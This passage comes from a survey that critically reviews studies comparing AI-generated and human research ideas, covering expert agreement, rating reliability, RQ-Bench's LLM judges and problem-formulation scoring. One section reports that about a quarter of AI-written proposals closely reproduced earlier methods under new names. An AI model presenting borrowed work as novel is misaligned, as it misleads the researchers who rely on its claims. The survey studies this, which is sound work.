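In this survey, too, the AI models answered questions that people had posed. Bao and colleagues illustrate their method by asking why borrowers repay small loans more reliably when the members of a group are liable for one another's debts. The human hypothesis is that members monitor and pressure one another. A model might earn a high novelty rating for a different explanation, but a person had noticed the puzzle and decided it was worth explaining.

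The survey's best-known result comes from a text classifier, not from the scientists' ratings. Bao and colleagues trained the classifier to spot null hypotheses, which claim that there is no effect or relationship, and found that every AI model proposed them less often than human authors did. Rating ideas one at a time could not have revealed this, because five hypotheses may each be novel and plausible while a whole kind of hypothesis is missing from the set.

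### People and models given the same task

Three studies outside natural language processing scored human and AI work side by side. None found a significant difference between people and models working alone, but all three are small.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, evaluates project planning separately from the choice of problem. The study used eight projects that human experts had conceived. For each project, one researcher who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote one from the same title, background and goal. Four of the paper's authors rated the 32 plans on clarity, methods, resources and feasibility, without knowing who or what had written them. The human plans averaged 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51.

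With only eight human plans, the standard error of their average is about 0.2 points, so the study could have missed a real difference of a few tenths. The averages also hide variation between projects, since reviewers preferred the human plan in five and the AI plans in three. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' lead over it, and conclude that the comparison depends on how much effort each person made. That is probably right, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lead is the AI score minus the human score. If the AI plans had received the same score in every project, the correlation would have been −1 regardless of how much effort people made.

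The blinding was imperfect, as reviewers correctly identified 72 percent of human plans and 79 percent of AI plans, whereas the experts in Stanford's small test did no better than chance. Liu and colleagues had corrected only the grammar and spelling of the human plans, while Si and colleagues had rewritten everything in one style. The physicists recognised human work by its citations, first-person wording and jargon such as "donuts", and they suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean" or had a timeline in round numbers. Some of these cues are part of a plan's content, so rewriting could not remove them without changing what reviewers are supposed to judge.

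In medicine, *Can large language models help young researchers develop new clinical research ideas?* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, compared ideas about eye disease from three researchers, three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2), and researchers who drafted ideas themselves and then improved them with a model. The participants worked from a topic, from a published paper, and in a group discussion. Fifteen ophthalmologists scored the ideas without knowing the source, and their guesses about the source were only slightly better than chance. Their kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.09. With three equally large groups, this means they were right about 39 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance.

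Models alone did not differ significantly from researchers alone in overall score (p = 0.951). Researchers with a model did better than researchers without one (p < 0.0001), except in the group discussion, where the model made no significant difference. Some of the gain may come from revision itself, because the assisted ideas had gone through a second round of work and the study had no group that revised its ideas without a model. The small p-value is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a handful of people wrote all the human ideas and a simple t-test does not account for several ideas coming from the same person.

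Gu and Krenn ran another check with six group leaders in physics-related fields. Seven PhD students wrote 148 ideas for them, and GPT-5.2, a much newer model than the GPT-4 of the main study, wrote 160 from the same material. The leaders, who weren't told the source of each idea, rated the students' ideas 2.47 for interest on average and GPT-5.2's 2.58. Based on the reported standard errors, the difference of 0.11 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, and the true uncertainty is larger because only six people did the rating. GPT-5.2 therefore had no clear lead, even though the students had no internet access and only ten minutes per idea, far less time than the writers at Stanford had.

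### The novelty lead outside Stanford

Very little of this evidence tests the claim that AI ideas are more novel than human ones. Ideation Arena ranks AI systems only against each other, so the system it rates highest for novelty could produce ideas that are more or less novel than an expert's. In Bao and colleagues' study, authors rated novelty but saw no competing human hypotheses. Liu and colleagues deliberately left novelty out, and Gu and Krenn asked about interest, which is closer to the excitement score in the Stanford study. AI ideas scored higher than human ideas on excitement in that study. Gu and Krenn's comparison does not reproduce that lead, but it is too small to rule one out.

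The ophthalmology study comes closest, because its blinded experts scored human and AI ideas for novelty among other qualities. The idea with the highest novelty score came from a researcher working with a model, not from a model alone. One idea out of 105 is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the Stanford claim. Yang and colleagues also noticed that models tended to propose similar ideas. Given the same paper on an AI system for diabetic eye disease, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both proposed studying the system's cost-effectiveness, which a reviewer who sees only one of the proposals may consider novel.

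The survey of authors suggests one reason why the AI ideas' lead in the Stanford novelty ratings, even if real, might mean less than it seems to. If scientists call an idea novel when it is unlike their own work, AI ideas may score well with specialists simply because they are further from what specialists usually do. The Stanford reviewers did complain that human ideas stayed close to the field's usual problems and datasets. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Stanford ideas, and distance from current work is part of what novelty means. But ideas far from current work are easy to produce, and a novelty rating alone does not show whether they are worth pursuing.

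## How far expert ratings agree, drift and miss earlier work

A novelty rating is informative only if other experts would rate the idea similarly. To check this, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers in half. They used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then measured how often the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56.1 percent of the time, only a little better than chance.

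Conference reviewers agree more often. The comparable figure is 66.0 percent for NeurIPS 2021, a large machine learning conference that sent some submissions to two separate committees, and 71.9 percent for about 1,200 ICLR 2024 submissions. Si and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to conference reviewers being able to see experimental results. That is probably right, but the comparison is also a little unfair to the Stanford reviewers because most of their ideas had only two reviewers, so each half was usually one person. Conference papers usually have three or more reviewers, and averages of several scores agree better than single scores.

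### How reliable an average rating is

In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used the Stanford data to estimate how far an idea's average score can be trusted, which an agreement percentage doesn't show. They made the estimate because they wanted to compare automatic scorers with human reviewers. They used the 228 ratings of the 49 human ideas and the 49 ideas that the AI system had ranked highest. About two-thirds of these ideas had just two ratings.

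Yu and colleagues split each idea's ratings at random into two halves, averaged each half, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of averages. Over 2,000 random splits, the correlation for novelty averaged 0.262. This figure describes panels of half the size, so they used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full panel:

2 × 0.262 / (1 + 0.262) ≈ 0.415

About 42 percent of the variation in the ideas' average novelty scores reflects differences that a fresh panel of the same size would also find. The rest depends on who reviewed which idea and on what day. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 11.3 to 60.5 percent. Yu and colleagues call it approximate because the number of ratings varied between ideas and the halves were not always equal.

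Part of the shared 42 percent comes from the AI ideas' overall lead in novelty. That lead accounts for nearly a fifth of the reviewers' agreement, as roughly estimated from its size, so they agreed even less about which human ideas, or which AI ideas, were the most novel. For feasibility, the reliability was only 0.219, with an interval from −0.172 to 0.472. Because this interval includes zero, the feasibility ratings may contain no shared judgement at all.

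Low reliability does not overturn the Stanford comparison of AI and human ideas, for the same reason that Ideation Arena's ranking of systems was stable: averaging cancels much of the noise. But it matters to anyone who wants to use the ratings to choose individual ideas or predict which will succeed. Even if someone could measure an outcome perfectly, noise in the ratings would limit their correlation with it to about the square root of their reliability:

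√0.415 ≈ 0.64

If an idea's real novelty correlated at 0.5 with its later success, the ratings would correlate with that success at only about 0.32. Given the interval around 0.415, the ceiling could lie between 0.34 and 0.78.

Collecting more ratings raises the ceiling. With *k* ratings per idea, the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula is

reliability = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

where *r* is the reliability of a single rating. The Stanford ideas had 2.33 ratings on average, which makes *r* about 0.23.

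| Ratings per idea | Reliability | Highest expected correlation with a perfectly measured outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 2.33 (Stanford average) | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 13 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.8, which researchers often treat as good, would take about 13 ratings per idea. At the Stanford study's pay and typical reviewing time, rating each idea would cost $325 and take about seven hours of experts' time. The figure of 13 is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how reliable the Stanford averages are. Six ratings would be enough if their reliability is really 0.605, but more than 70 would be needed if it is 0.113.

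### How another study found near-perfect agreement

In *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (2024), Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the text of 46 computer science papers, with any passages on future work removed, and asked each model for five follow-up ideas per paper. Researchers rated the 460 ideas, each judging those based on their own paper. Two co-authors of the same paper both rated a fifth of the ideas, and their ratings had a kappa of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

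These pairs had an unusual amount in common. They had written the paper that the ideas extended, had probably read much of the same literature, and may have already agreed on which follow-ups were worth doing. The published design also included nothing to stop them from discussing the form. The Stanford reviewers, by contrast, were judging strangers' proposals, and each knew the topic from a different angle.

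The questions were also easier to agree on. Two of the three had yes-or-no answers: whether the idea was relevant to the paper's topic, and whether it was possible or too impractical or vague. The authors judged 93 percent of GPT-4's ideas relevant and 97 percent possible. The third question, on novelty, had five levels, defined largely by how many people had already tried the idea. "Moderately novel" meant a promising direction that many researchers had explored, and "very novel" meant a good one that only a few had pursued. How many people have tried an idea is close to a question of fact, so coauthors can agree on it more easily than on the Stanford form's test of whether an idea is new enough for a paper, which is more a matter of taste.

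Kumar and colleagues don't link the kappa of 0.83 to any one of the three questions. If it refers to novelty, coauthors would have had to pick the same level about 88 percent of the time, since chance agreement would be about 29 percent given how GPT-4's ratings were spread over the five levels. Only about 92 ideas received two ratings, and these would come from about nine papers if each pair of coauthors rated every idea from their paper. The study therefore gives little reason to expect experts in general to agree this well. Agreement between coauthors also doesn't show whether both have missed a relevant paper.

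### Whether experts agree with themselves

Experts disagree with one another partly because each is inconsistent. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers in six departments at Duke University rate the same idea twice, a median of 23 days apart, without telling them it would be repeated. Each survey contained six AI-generated ideas and one human idea, which a language model had summarised from a published paper close to the participant's field. Only the human idea was always the same in both surveys. Participants gave it an overall score from 0 to 10 and rated it on eight narrower qualities.

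For the overall score, the intraclass correlation was 0.586, with a 95 percent interval from 0.348 to 0.759. This statistic is 1 if everyone repeats their score exactly and close to 0 if earlier scores don't predict later ones. A few people who changed their scores drastically lowered it. Removing one participant raises it to 0.671, and removing four raises it to 0.738. With everyone included, Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's score must change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before we can be confident that the change is more than noise.

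Consistency on the narrower qualities varied. Kappa was 0.63 for acceptability (whether the idea breaks social or legal norms), 0.60 for originality, 0.56 for how far the idea departs from established approaches, 0.54 for effectiveness, 0.52 for ease of implementation and 0.42 for relevance to the stated problem. It was only 0.29 for how explicitly the idea links an action to an expected result, and 0.28 for clarity. Participants rated those two on three-point scales instead of four-point ones. If most gave the top mark both times, kappa could be low even though few changed their answer.

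The overall score rose by an average of 0.44 points, but the 95 percent interval runs from −0.12 to +1.01, so the rise could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues screened for outliers in eight ways, and the rise was statistically significant in only one. The data therefore don't fully support the word "drifts" in the title. Standards may have shifted, but ordinary inconsistency, with some people's scores going up and others' going down, would produce much the same results.

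Zhang and colleagues looked for a cause and found none. The idea's position in the survey, the quality of the ideas before it, the time of day, the number of days between surveys, and whether the participant was a faculty member made no significant difference. Participants' ratings of the narrower qualities, weighted by how important they considered each, strongly predicted the overall score, but this explains little because they gave all these ratings to the same idea in the same sitting. In a separate group, 24 researchers saw all seven ideas twice, and their scores rose by 0.13 points, which is not significant, so familiarity with the form doesn't seem to raise scores by itself. The relative weight that researchers gave to the eight qualities did not change significantly either.

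The test of the number of days between ratings checks only whether longer gaps went with higher or lower scores. A longer gap might instead make people less consistent without moving the average, so a better test would check whether the size of the change, up or down, grows with time.

Even a small shift in standards can mislead someone who compares ratings from different dates. Between the two surveys, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to select the AI ideas for the second. The new AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the human idea, which was the same in both surveys, gained 0.44 points. After the researchers subtracted each participant's change on the human idea, the gain for the AI ideas became −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to +0.45, so the tuning may have helped a little or not at all. The Stanford comparison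 doesn't have this problem, because its reviewers scored human and AI ideas over the same period.

The Duke and Stanford figures together give a rough idea of where disagreement comes from. A single novelty rating at Stanford had a reliability of about 0.23 across reviewers. When Duke researchers repeated their own originality ratings, the two sets agreed with a kappa of 0.60. If these figures are comparable, about 23 percent of the variation in single ratings comes from differences between ideas that reviewers generally recognise, about 37 percent comes from each reviewer's lasting tastes and overall generosity, and about 40 percent changes from one occasion to the next. The fields, scales and statistics differ, so these shares could easily be off by ten points or more, but personal taste and inconsistency both seem to matter a good deal.

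### Earlier work that reviewers miss

Reviewers may also agree that an idea is new and all be wrong, because none of them knows the paper that already contains it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search for earlier papers containing the ideas in 50 AI-written documents on machine learning and language models. Thirty-six were proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with the Stanford system's code, four were sample proposals from the Stanford study, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that also runs experiments and writes up the results.

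The experts scored each document's similarity to earlier work from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the whole method corresponded step by step to methods in one or two earlier papers, and a 4 meant that a significant part of it combined two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi count both scores as plagiarism. When an expert gave either one, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier work's authors and adjusted the score according to the replies. Of the 50 documents, seven ended with a confirmed 5 and five with a confirmed 4, a total of 24 percent. Six more had a 4 or a 5 that no source author had confirmed, and including them raises the total to 36 percent. The confirmed rate was higher among the published samples (five of 14) than among the new proposals (seven of 36).

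One of the confirmed cases is "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", the graph-based Stanford proposal that reviewers had given a 6 for novelty. Gupta and Pruthi's expert gave it a 5 for similarity to *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun. The proposal's "resonance graph" is the paper's weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of answers is connected. The paper's authors agreed that the methods matched.

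Many of the Stanford reviews linked to earlier papers, so the reviewers were not careless. But a reviewer scoring novelty can stop once no similar paper comes to mind. Gupta and Pruthi explicitly asked experts to find the source, which gave them a reason to keep looking. They told the experts that the study's hypothesis was that there was significant plagiarism, and that they should be suspicious and think, "Let me find the original paper to prove this point."

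Such instructions make experts more likely to find real sources, but also more likely to see matches that don't exist. The published counts imply that source authors assessed 18 of the documents that experts had given a 4 or a 5 and lowered six of them to a 3 or less, so a third of the checked accusations did not hold up. Checking with source authors guards the 24 percent figure against overzealous experts, though source authors may themselves be quick to recognise their own work in somebody else's. Any sources the experts missed remain uncounted, because nobody checked the documents in which they had found nothing. Gupta and Pruthi think the true rate is probably higher, since the experts had limited time to search.

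The study did not have experts search for earlier sources of human proposals with the same suspicion. People also reinvent methods and sometimes copy them, as did the Stanford participant whose submission the organisers excluded. If experts found close sources for a quarter of the human ideas as well, the AI ideas' lead in novelty might remain. If they found them for only 5 percent, much of the lead could come from reviewers' failure to recognise old methods under new names. The Stanford ideas would suit this test well because blinded experts have already rated their novelty.

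The search also focused on methods much more than questions. Experts scored each proposal by comparing its method with existing methods, and were told that the method section was the most useful place to look. A proposal that used a borrowed method to answer a new question could receive a 5, so the 24 percent does not measure how often AI systems pose questions that someone has already asked.

### Whether software can find the sources

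To test automatic detectors, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. A language model given both the proposal and the original paper recognised the match about 89 percent of the time. When the original had to be found through Semantic Scholar, the success rate fell to 51.3 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 68.5 percent for GPT-4o. The success rate without search was 1.3 percent for Claude and 32.7 percent for GPT-4o. On a smaller set of 36 disguised papers, the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar found none of the sources.

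The main difficulty seems to be finding the right paper, since the models usually detected the match once they had it. This may explain why the Stanford system's own filter, which also searched Semantic Scholar, removed so few proposals. All 480 proposals in the test were disguised copies, so a detector that called everything plagiarised would have scored 100 percent. The results therefore don't show how often these tools would wrongly flag original ideas.

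The scores also date from early 2025, and because much stronger models have appeared since, the scores are a poor guide to current detectors. Yu and colleagues built a more recent novelty scorer that retrieves up to ten related papers and has three 2026 models estimate how much of an idea's method those papers already contain. Its scores correlate at 0.39 with the Stanford experts' novelty ratings, but this was measured on the same ideas that Yu and colleagues used to develop the scorer. The experts had also missed at least one close source themselves, so agreement with them doesn't show that the scorer can find such sources. A convincing test of current detectors would need both disguised copies and ideas that a determined expert search had failed to trace to earlier work.

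### Which errors more reviewers would correct

Averaging ratings from more reviewers evens out both differences in personal taste and day-to-day inconsistency, as long as the reviewers judge independently. Asking the same reviewers again evens out only the inconsistency, so for a fixed budget, 13 people who each rate an idea once are better than a few people who rate it several times.

Adding reviewers does not correct a preference they all share, such as a taste for unfamiliar terminology. The split-half method cannot detect a shared preference either, because the preference makes the two halves agree and so is counted as reliability. The 0.64 ceiling is therefore optimistic, since it would apply only if everything the reviewers agreed on were real novelty.

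Averaging more ratings may not correct for reviewers' ignorance of earlier work. Suppose one expert in ten would recognise the source of a disguised idea. A larger panel is more likely to include such an expert, and with 13 reviewers the chance is 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75 percent. But if one reviewer recognises the source and gives the idea a 2 for novelty while the other twelve give it a 6, the average only falls to 5.7. It would be better to send any earlier paper that a reviewer finds to the idea's other reviewers and ask them to score the idea again.

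## Rating research questions without a proposed method

Most of the ratings and searches described so far dealt mainly with methods. In 2026, a few researchers had people or language models judge the question alone, without a method. In the most detailed of these studies, language models usually preferred questions from a strong model to questions from published papers, while human experts preferred the published ones.

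### How RQ-Bench works

That study, RQ-Bench, uses 1,434 research questions that Sinhahajari and colleagues reconstructed from 746 computer science papers. They started with about 200,000 papers from January 2025 to April 2026 and kept only those that were in the most-cited tenth of their subfield and had appeared in a conference or journal.

Papers don't always state their research question, so language models inferred it in stages. Qwen3.5 picked the earlier works that inspired each paper or competed with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed the paper's main idea and contributions. Gemini 3 Flash read the passages around each citation and extracted the gaps that the paper both identified and addressed. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote questions linking the gaps to the contributions. Human checkers read 50 of these reference questions and agreed that each source paper addressed its question.

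Six models received the text of the earlier works, but not the paper itself, and each wrote five questions per case. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then acted as LLM judges, meaning that they scored the questions in place of human reviewers. They gave each question 0 to 3 points for three qualities:

- **Originality:** a paraphrase of something in the earlier works gets 0, and a framing found nowhere in them gets 3.
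- **Gap addressing:** a question that targets no gap gets 0, and one that targets a central gap gets 3.
- **Non-obviousness:** the next experiment any reader would propose gets 0, and an angle the earlier works don't hint at gets 3.

The judges were told to ignore everything they knew beyond the earlier works, so a question with a high score may already have been asked.

The judges scored each question on its own (standalone) and then scored the reference question and a model's five questions together (side by side). For each quality, Sinhahajari and colleagues took the model's highest-scoring question and counted a win if that question outscored the reference.

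### What the language models preferred

GPT-5.5 did best overall. The table shows the percentage of cases in which its best question beat the reference. The last two columns count only cases where both judges scored it higher.

| Quality | Gemini, standalone | Gemini, side by side | DeepSeek, standalone | DeepSeek, side by side | Both, standalone | Both, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
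| Originality | 56.1 | 74.0 | 56.7 | 51.4 | 38.4 | 46.0 |
| Gap addressing | 64.8 | 88.9 | 74.5 | 71.1 | 53.2 | 63.4 |
| Non-obviousness | 44.5 | 79.3 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 27.2 | 49.1 |

Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that side-by-side scoring amplifies the judges' preference for AI questions. This is clearly true of Gemini, but when DeepSeek was the judge, the AI questions' win rate rose only for non-obviousness and fell slightly for the other two qualities. The amplification may therefore be more specific to Gemini than general to language models.

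The win rates also look more impressive than they are, because GPT-5.5 had five chances to beat a single question. If all six questions were equally good and a judge ranked them at random with no ties, the best of the five would win

5 / 6 ≈ 83 percent

of the time. Scores from 0 to 3 produce many ties, which lower this figure, so Gemini may still have leaned towards GPT-5.5. But a win rate of 79 percent is not, by itself, good evidence of a bias.

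The judges also did not favor every AI-written question. In Gemini's side-by-side comparisons, the best of five questions from Qwen3 30B, the weakest model, won 39.5 percent of the time on non-obviousness and lost about as often.

### What two experts preferred

For 50 cases from natural language processing and machine learning, Sinhahajari and colleagues then asked two experts to compare the reference with GPT-5.5's best question on non-obviousness alone. The experts didn't know which was which.

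| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5 | Preferred the reference | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

Much of this result depends on Expert 1. About a quarter of the time, an expert with no preference would produce a split at least as uneven as Expert 2's 28 to 19.

The experts agreed with each other in 60 percent of cases, the two language models agreed in 52 percent, and an expert and a language model agreed in only 22 to 40 percent. Some of this agreement is automatic. Given how often each expert chose each option, they would have agreed by chance in

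0.14 × 0.38 + 0.78 × 0.56 + 0.08 × 0.06 ≈ 49 percent

of cases, so their kappa is only about 0.2. The same calculation for Expert 1 and Gemini gives 19 percent, compared with the actual 22. For all four pairings of an expert with a language model, agreement was two to four points above chance.

The language models' verdicts were therefore almost unrelated to the experts' verdicts, although the totals might suggest they were the reverse. Correcting for a general preference for AI questions would fix the totals, but it would not help identify the individual questions that experts consider less obvious.

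### Two kinds of narrowness

The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions were phrased as research gaps but were narrow and too closely tied to the earlier works. Sinhahajari and colleagues turned this complaint into two measures, each scored from 0 (broad) to 3 (narrow).

Source-boundedness is how much a question depends on the method, data or results of one earlier paper. For example, after reading about AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, GPT-5.5 asked how AlphaZero's board representation and scoring would have to change for shogi's entering-king rule. The answer would interest few people who don't work on AlphaZero.

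Diagnostic framing is the degree to which a question asks for an analysis, such as finding which factors predict a result, rather than a new method, mechanism or direction. One example in the judges' instructions asks which training signals predict reward hacking (earning a reward in ways the designers didn't intend) across several training methods. It is diagnostic but not source-bound.

Treating diagnostic framing as narrowness is questionable. Asking whether a model's internal state marks its confident false answers as doubtful would probably score high on diagnostic framing, as would much worthwhile science. Sinhahajari and colleagues accept that diagnostic questions aren't always bad.

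The same two language models scored how narrow the questions were. Averaged over both judges, the references scored 0.47 for source-boundedness, and GPT-5.5's least source-bound questions scored 1.17. Scores for diagnostic framing hardly differed between the two when the judges saw questions one at a time, and in 2.9 percent of cases at least one judge rated GPT-5.5's best question as more diagnostic than the reference. When the judges saw the questions side by side, that share rose to 53.4 percent, although they were told not to let the other questions affect a score. The measure therefore seems too sensitive to presentation to be of much use.

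Sinhahajari and colleagues argue that source-boundedness explains the experts' choices. When judging non-obviousness, Expert 1 chose the question that the language models rated less source-bound in 72 to 76 percent of cases, and Expert 2 did so in 46 to 50 percent. But always picking the reference question would have matched Expert 1 in 78 percent of cases and Expert 2 in 56 percent. The figures show that reference questions tend to win on both measures, but not that the experts preferred questions because they were less source-bound.

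Comparing embeddings takes less work but also fails, because a question can share a paper's vocabulary and still lead well beyond it. Sinhahajari and colleagues compared the embeddings of questions with those of earlier works and found that the reference questions were closer to the earlier works than the AI questions were.

Much of the narrowness came from the instructions. Sinhahajari and colleagues told the models to write specific questions and not to bring in themes from outside the text. When they removed these instructions and reran Gemini 3.1 Pro, the source-boundedness of its questions fell from 1.00 to 0.47 in Gemini's own standalone scoring, the same as the references. The non-obviousness score also fell, from 1.81 to 1.46. In 50 new comparisons, the experts still preferred the references, by 31 to 12 and 28 to 18. As judges, Gemini preferred its own questions by 25 to 11, and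 DeepSeek was almost evenly split.

### Which way the design pushes the result

Hindsight gives the reference questions an advantage. In the AlphaZero case, the reference question is how tree search could support the training of language models to reason. Both experts preferred it to the question about shogi, but both language models disagreed. The AlphaZero paper dates from 2017 and is about board games. The researchers who later asked about language models had seen years of further work, while GPT-5.5 was instructed to stay within the text. The top score for non-obviousness requires an angle that the earlier works don't hint at, which is close to what those instructions ruled out.

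The selection of papers also favors the references, because questions behind highly cited papers are probably better than the typical question a researcher pursues. Experts in the same field may have recognised some of these questions and rated them higher because the papers were successful.

The effect of the wording is harder to assess. Gemini wrote the reference questions, so both sets read like a language model's writing, which helps with blinding. This also makes it unlikely that Gemini preferred GPT-5.5's questions merely because of a bias toward its own style. But Gemini had seen each paper's contributions and included some of them in the references. One reference question is how a "stepwise process reward model" could improve a technique for speeding up language models, which gives away the method. A question that contains its own solution can easily look less obvious than an open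 one, so this probably biased the experts toward the references. It also means that RQ-Bench does not fully separate questions from methods.

Taking the best of five favors the models, at least when language models do the scoring. It probably helped GPT-5.5 much less with the experts. The LLM judges and the experts agreed so little that, if the judges' scores determined which question the experts saw, the choice was close to random by the experts' standards.

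A model that had seen the papers could have repeated their questions, which would favor the models. There is little sign of this, because the models' closest questions averaged between 1.00 and 1.33 on a 0-to-4 scale of overlap with the reference, where 1 means the same topic but a different question. Familiarity could also affect the ratings, since a language model that knows the published paper may judge the paper's question to be less surprising.

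*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) also compares AI output with published papers, but scores the problem separately from other research decisions. The AI ideas matched the human paper on 24 percent of the items about the problem, and on only 5 percent of the items for each of the other dimensions. AI systems seem to find roughly the same problem as people more often than the same approach to it, though a match doesn't show that the problem was good.

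The features that affected the experts' comparison mostly favored the references, so the experts' preference probably overstates how much better human questions are. The weak link between the language models' verdicts and the experts' is harder to dismiss, although it is based on two experts and 100 comparisons.

### When language models understate novelty

Language models can make new research questions sound older than they are. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) took 40 questions from newly accepted papers and asked models whether anyone had studied them. When GPT-6 Astra had to make a judgement, it correctly classed 98 percent as unstudied. In ordinary answers, it plainly said this for only 8 percent and made the rest sound partly studied. All six leading systems had a gap between their judgements and their ordinary answers, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage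 points.

A model that called everything unstudied would also do well on these 40 questions, but Zyskind also tested questions that the supplied papers did answer. The models correctly reported these as studied in 88 to 100 percent of ordinary answers. Building each answer from the model's explicit judgement and separate checks of the cited papers raised the rate at which Astra clearly reported open questions as open from 8 to 95 percent.

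This is consistent with RQ-Bench, because whether anyone has studied a question is narrower and more factual than whether the question is obvious. But it means a language model's rating of a question's novelty can depend heavily on how one asks for it.

### Scoring how well a problem is formulated

A question can be new and still be too vague to work on. To test SGHA, the Structural Gap Hypothesis Agent, Gharat and Komiyama wrote a guide for scoring whether a question is specific enough to work on. SGHA reads up to 250 papers on a topic and looks for patterns across them, such as a method that relies on an assumption which other evidence suggests may fail. It then writes a problem formulation with assumptions, an objective, a test of success and a list of terms that still need defining.

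The guide has ten criteria, scored from 0 to 10. Judges must not reward a polished plan if the problem it addresses is vague. Five of the criteria apply to almost any formulation, as two hypothetical versions of the question about false answers show.

The weak version is "Language models are often overconfident. This project will investigate how they can become more aware of the limits of their knowledge."

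The strong version reads: "When a model answers short factual questions that have one checkable answer, and does so without hedging words, does its internal state distinguish its true answers from its false ones? The answer is yes if some measure of that state ranks the true answer above the false one in at least 75 percent of random pairs, on questions not used to develop the measure. We assume that errors come from missing knowledge. We have not yet defined which expressions count as hedging."

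| Criterion | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Names a concern but asks no definite question | Asks one question |
| Well-posedness | Gives no way to recognise an answer | Defines a "yes", but a "no" is hard to establish because an untried measure might work |
| Formalizability | "Aware" has no measurable counterpart | Translates directly into a ranking test |
| Scope control | Covers every task and every model | Covers one kind of question |
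| Handling of ambiguity | Doesn't mention that "aware" is undefined | Admits that "hedging" is undefined |

On Gharat and Komiyama's scale, the weak version would score about a 3, meaning the formulation is very vague and missing major pieces. The strong version might score a 7, for its clear structure and reasonable technical detail.

None of the ten criteria covers significance, and judges must not check novelty against the outside literature. A carefully formulated question about how often one model misnames capital cities could therefore score well on all five criteria in the table. A separate criterion for nontriviality would lower its marks somewhat, but the guide mainly measures whether a problem is ready to work on, not whether it is worth working on.

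Five language models, not experts, used the guide to compare 15 formulations from SGHA with 15 from each of the other systems. SGHA, running on a small model, averaged 5.99 for overall quality, while the idea-writing part of AI Scientist-v2 averaged 5.84 with the much larger Claude Opus. The whole difference comes from two topics that each had only one formulation per system. On the other three topics, which supplied the remaining 13 formulations from each system, the two systems' total scores were equal.

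The scores for individual criteria differed much more. Claude Opus led on clarity, technical detail, nontriviality and scope control. SGHA led on handling ambiguity, by 7.61 to 3.57, but it has a dedicated field for undefined terms and AI Scientist-v2 does not. The judges had to treat an absent field as missing and give no more than 6 for ambiguity without it. SGHA's lead therefore partly reflects its template, which may also have undermined the blinding by making SGHA's outputs easy to recognise.

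Listing undefined terms is useful to a researcher, but the terms still need definitions. One of SGHA's best-scoring formulations is about when an algorithm can keep learning which of several linked options gives the highest reward if conditions change abruptly. The goal is to find a precise boundary between cases where learning is possible and cases where it isn't, but the formulation lists "network structure", "boundary" and the type of feedback as undefined. The judges gave it 6.6 overall, though an expert might reasonably object that its central terms are still undefined.

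### Questions in medicine, mathematics and AI alignment

Outside computer science, Gu and Krenn come closest to testing research questions on a large scale with human judges. The suggestions they sent to Max Planck group leaders consisted of a project title and research questions, but a title can hint at a method, and the leaders did not score the questions separately.

In medicine, *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* notes that few studies have compared AI-generated questions with experts' questions. For *Patient-Centered Research Through Artificial Intelligence to Identify Priorities in Cancer Care*, three breast oncologists and three dermatologists rated topics that ChatGPT had derived from patients' concerns. They scored meaningfulness separately from novelty, which is sensible because a topic can be new to the literature but of no use to patients. *ChatGPT assisted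 generation of systematic review ideas in urooncology* instead counts a topic as new if two databases contain no earlier systematic review of it, and acknowledges that this does not assess quality, feasibility or clinical priority.

Mathematics is a natural place to rate questions on their own, because a conjecture states a problem without saying how to solve it. But most expert ratings so far concern wording. In *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), four PhD students reviewed research-level problem statements they had chosen from a larger pool, and 93.5 percent of the reviews gave full marks for assumptions and well-posedness. The students didn't rate novelty or importance. Clear wording also doesn't show that a problem is open. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), a stronger model rechecked 2,261 conjectures that a weaker one had labelled as open and rejected 337 of them.

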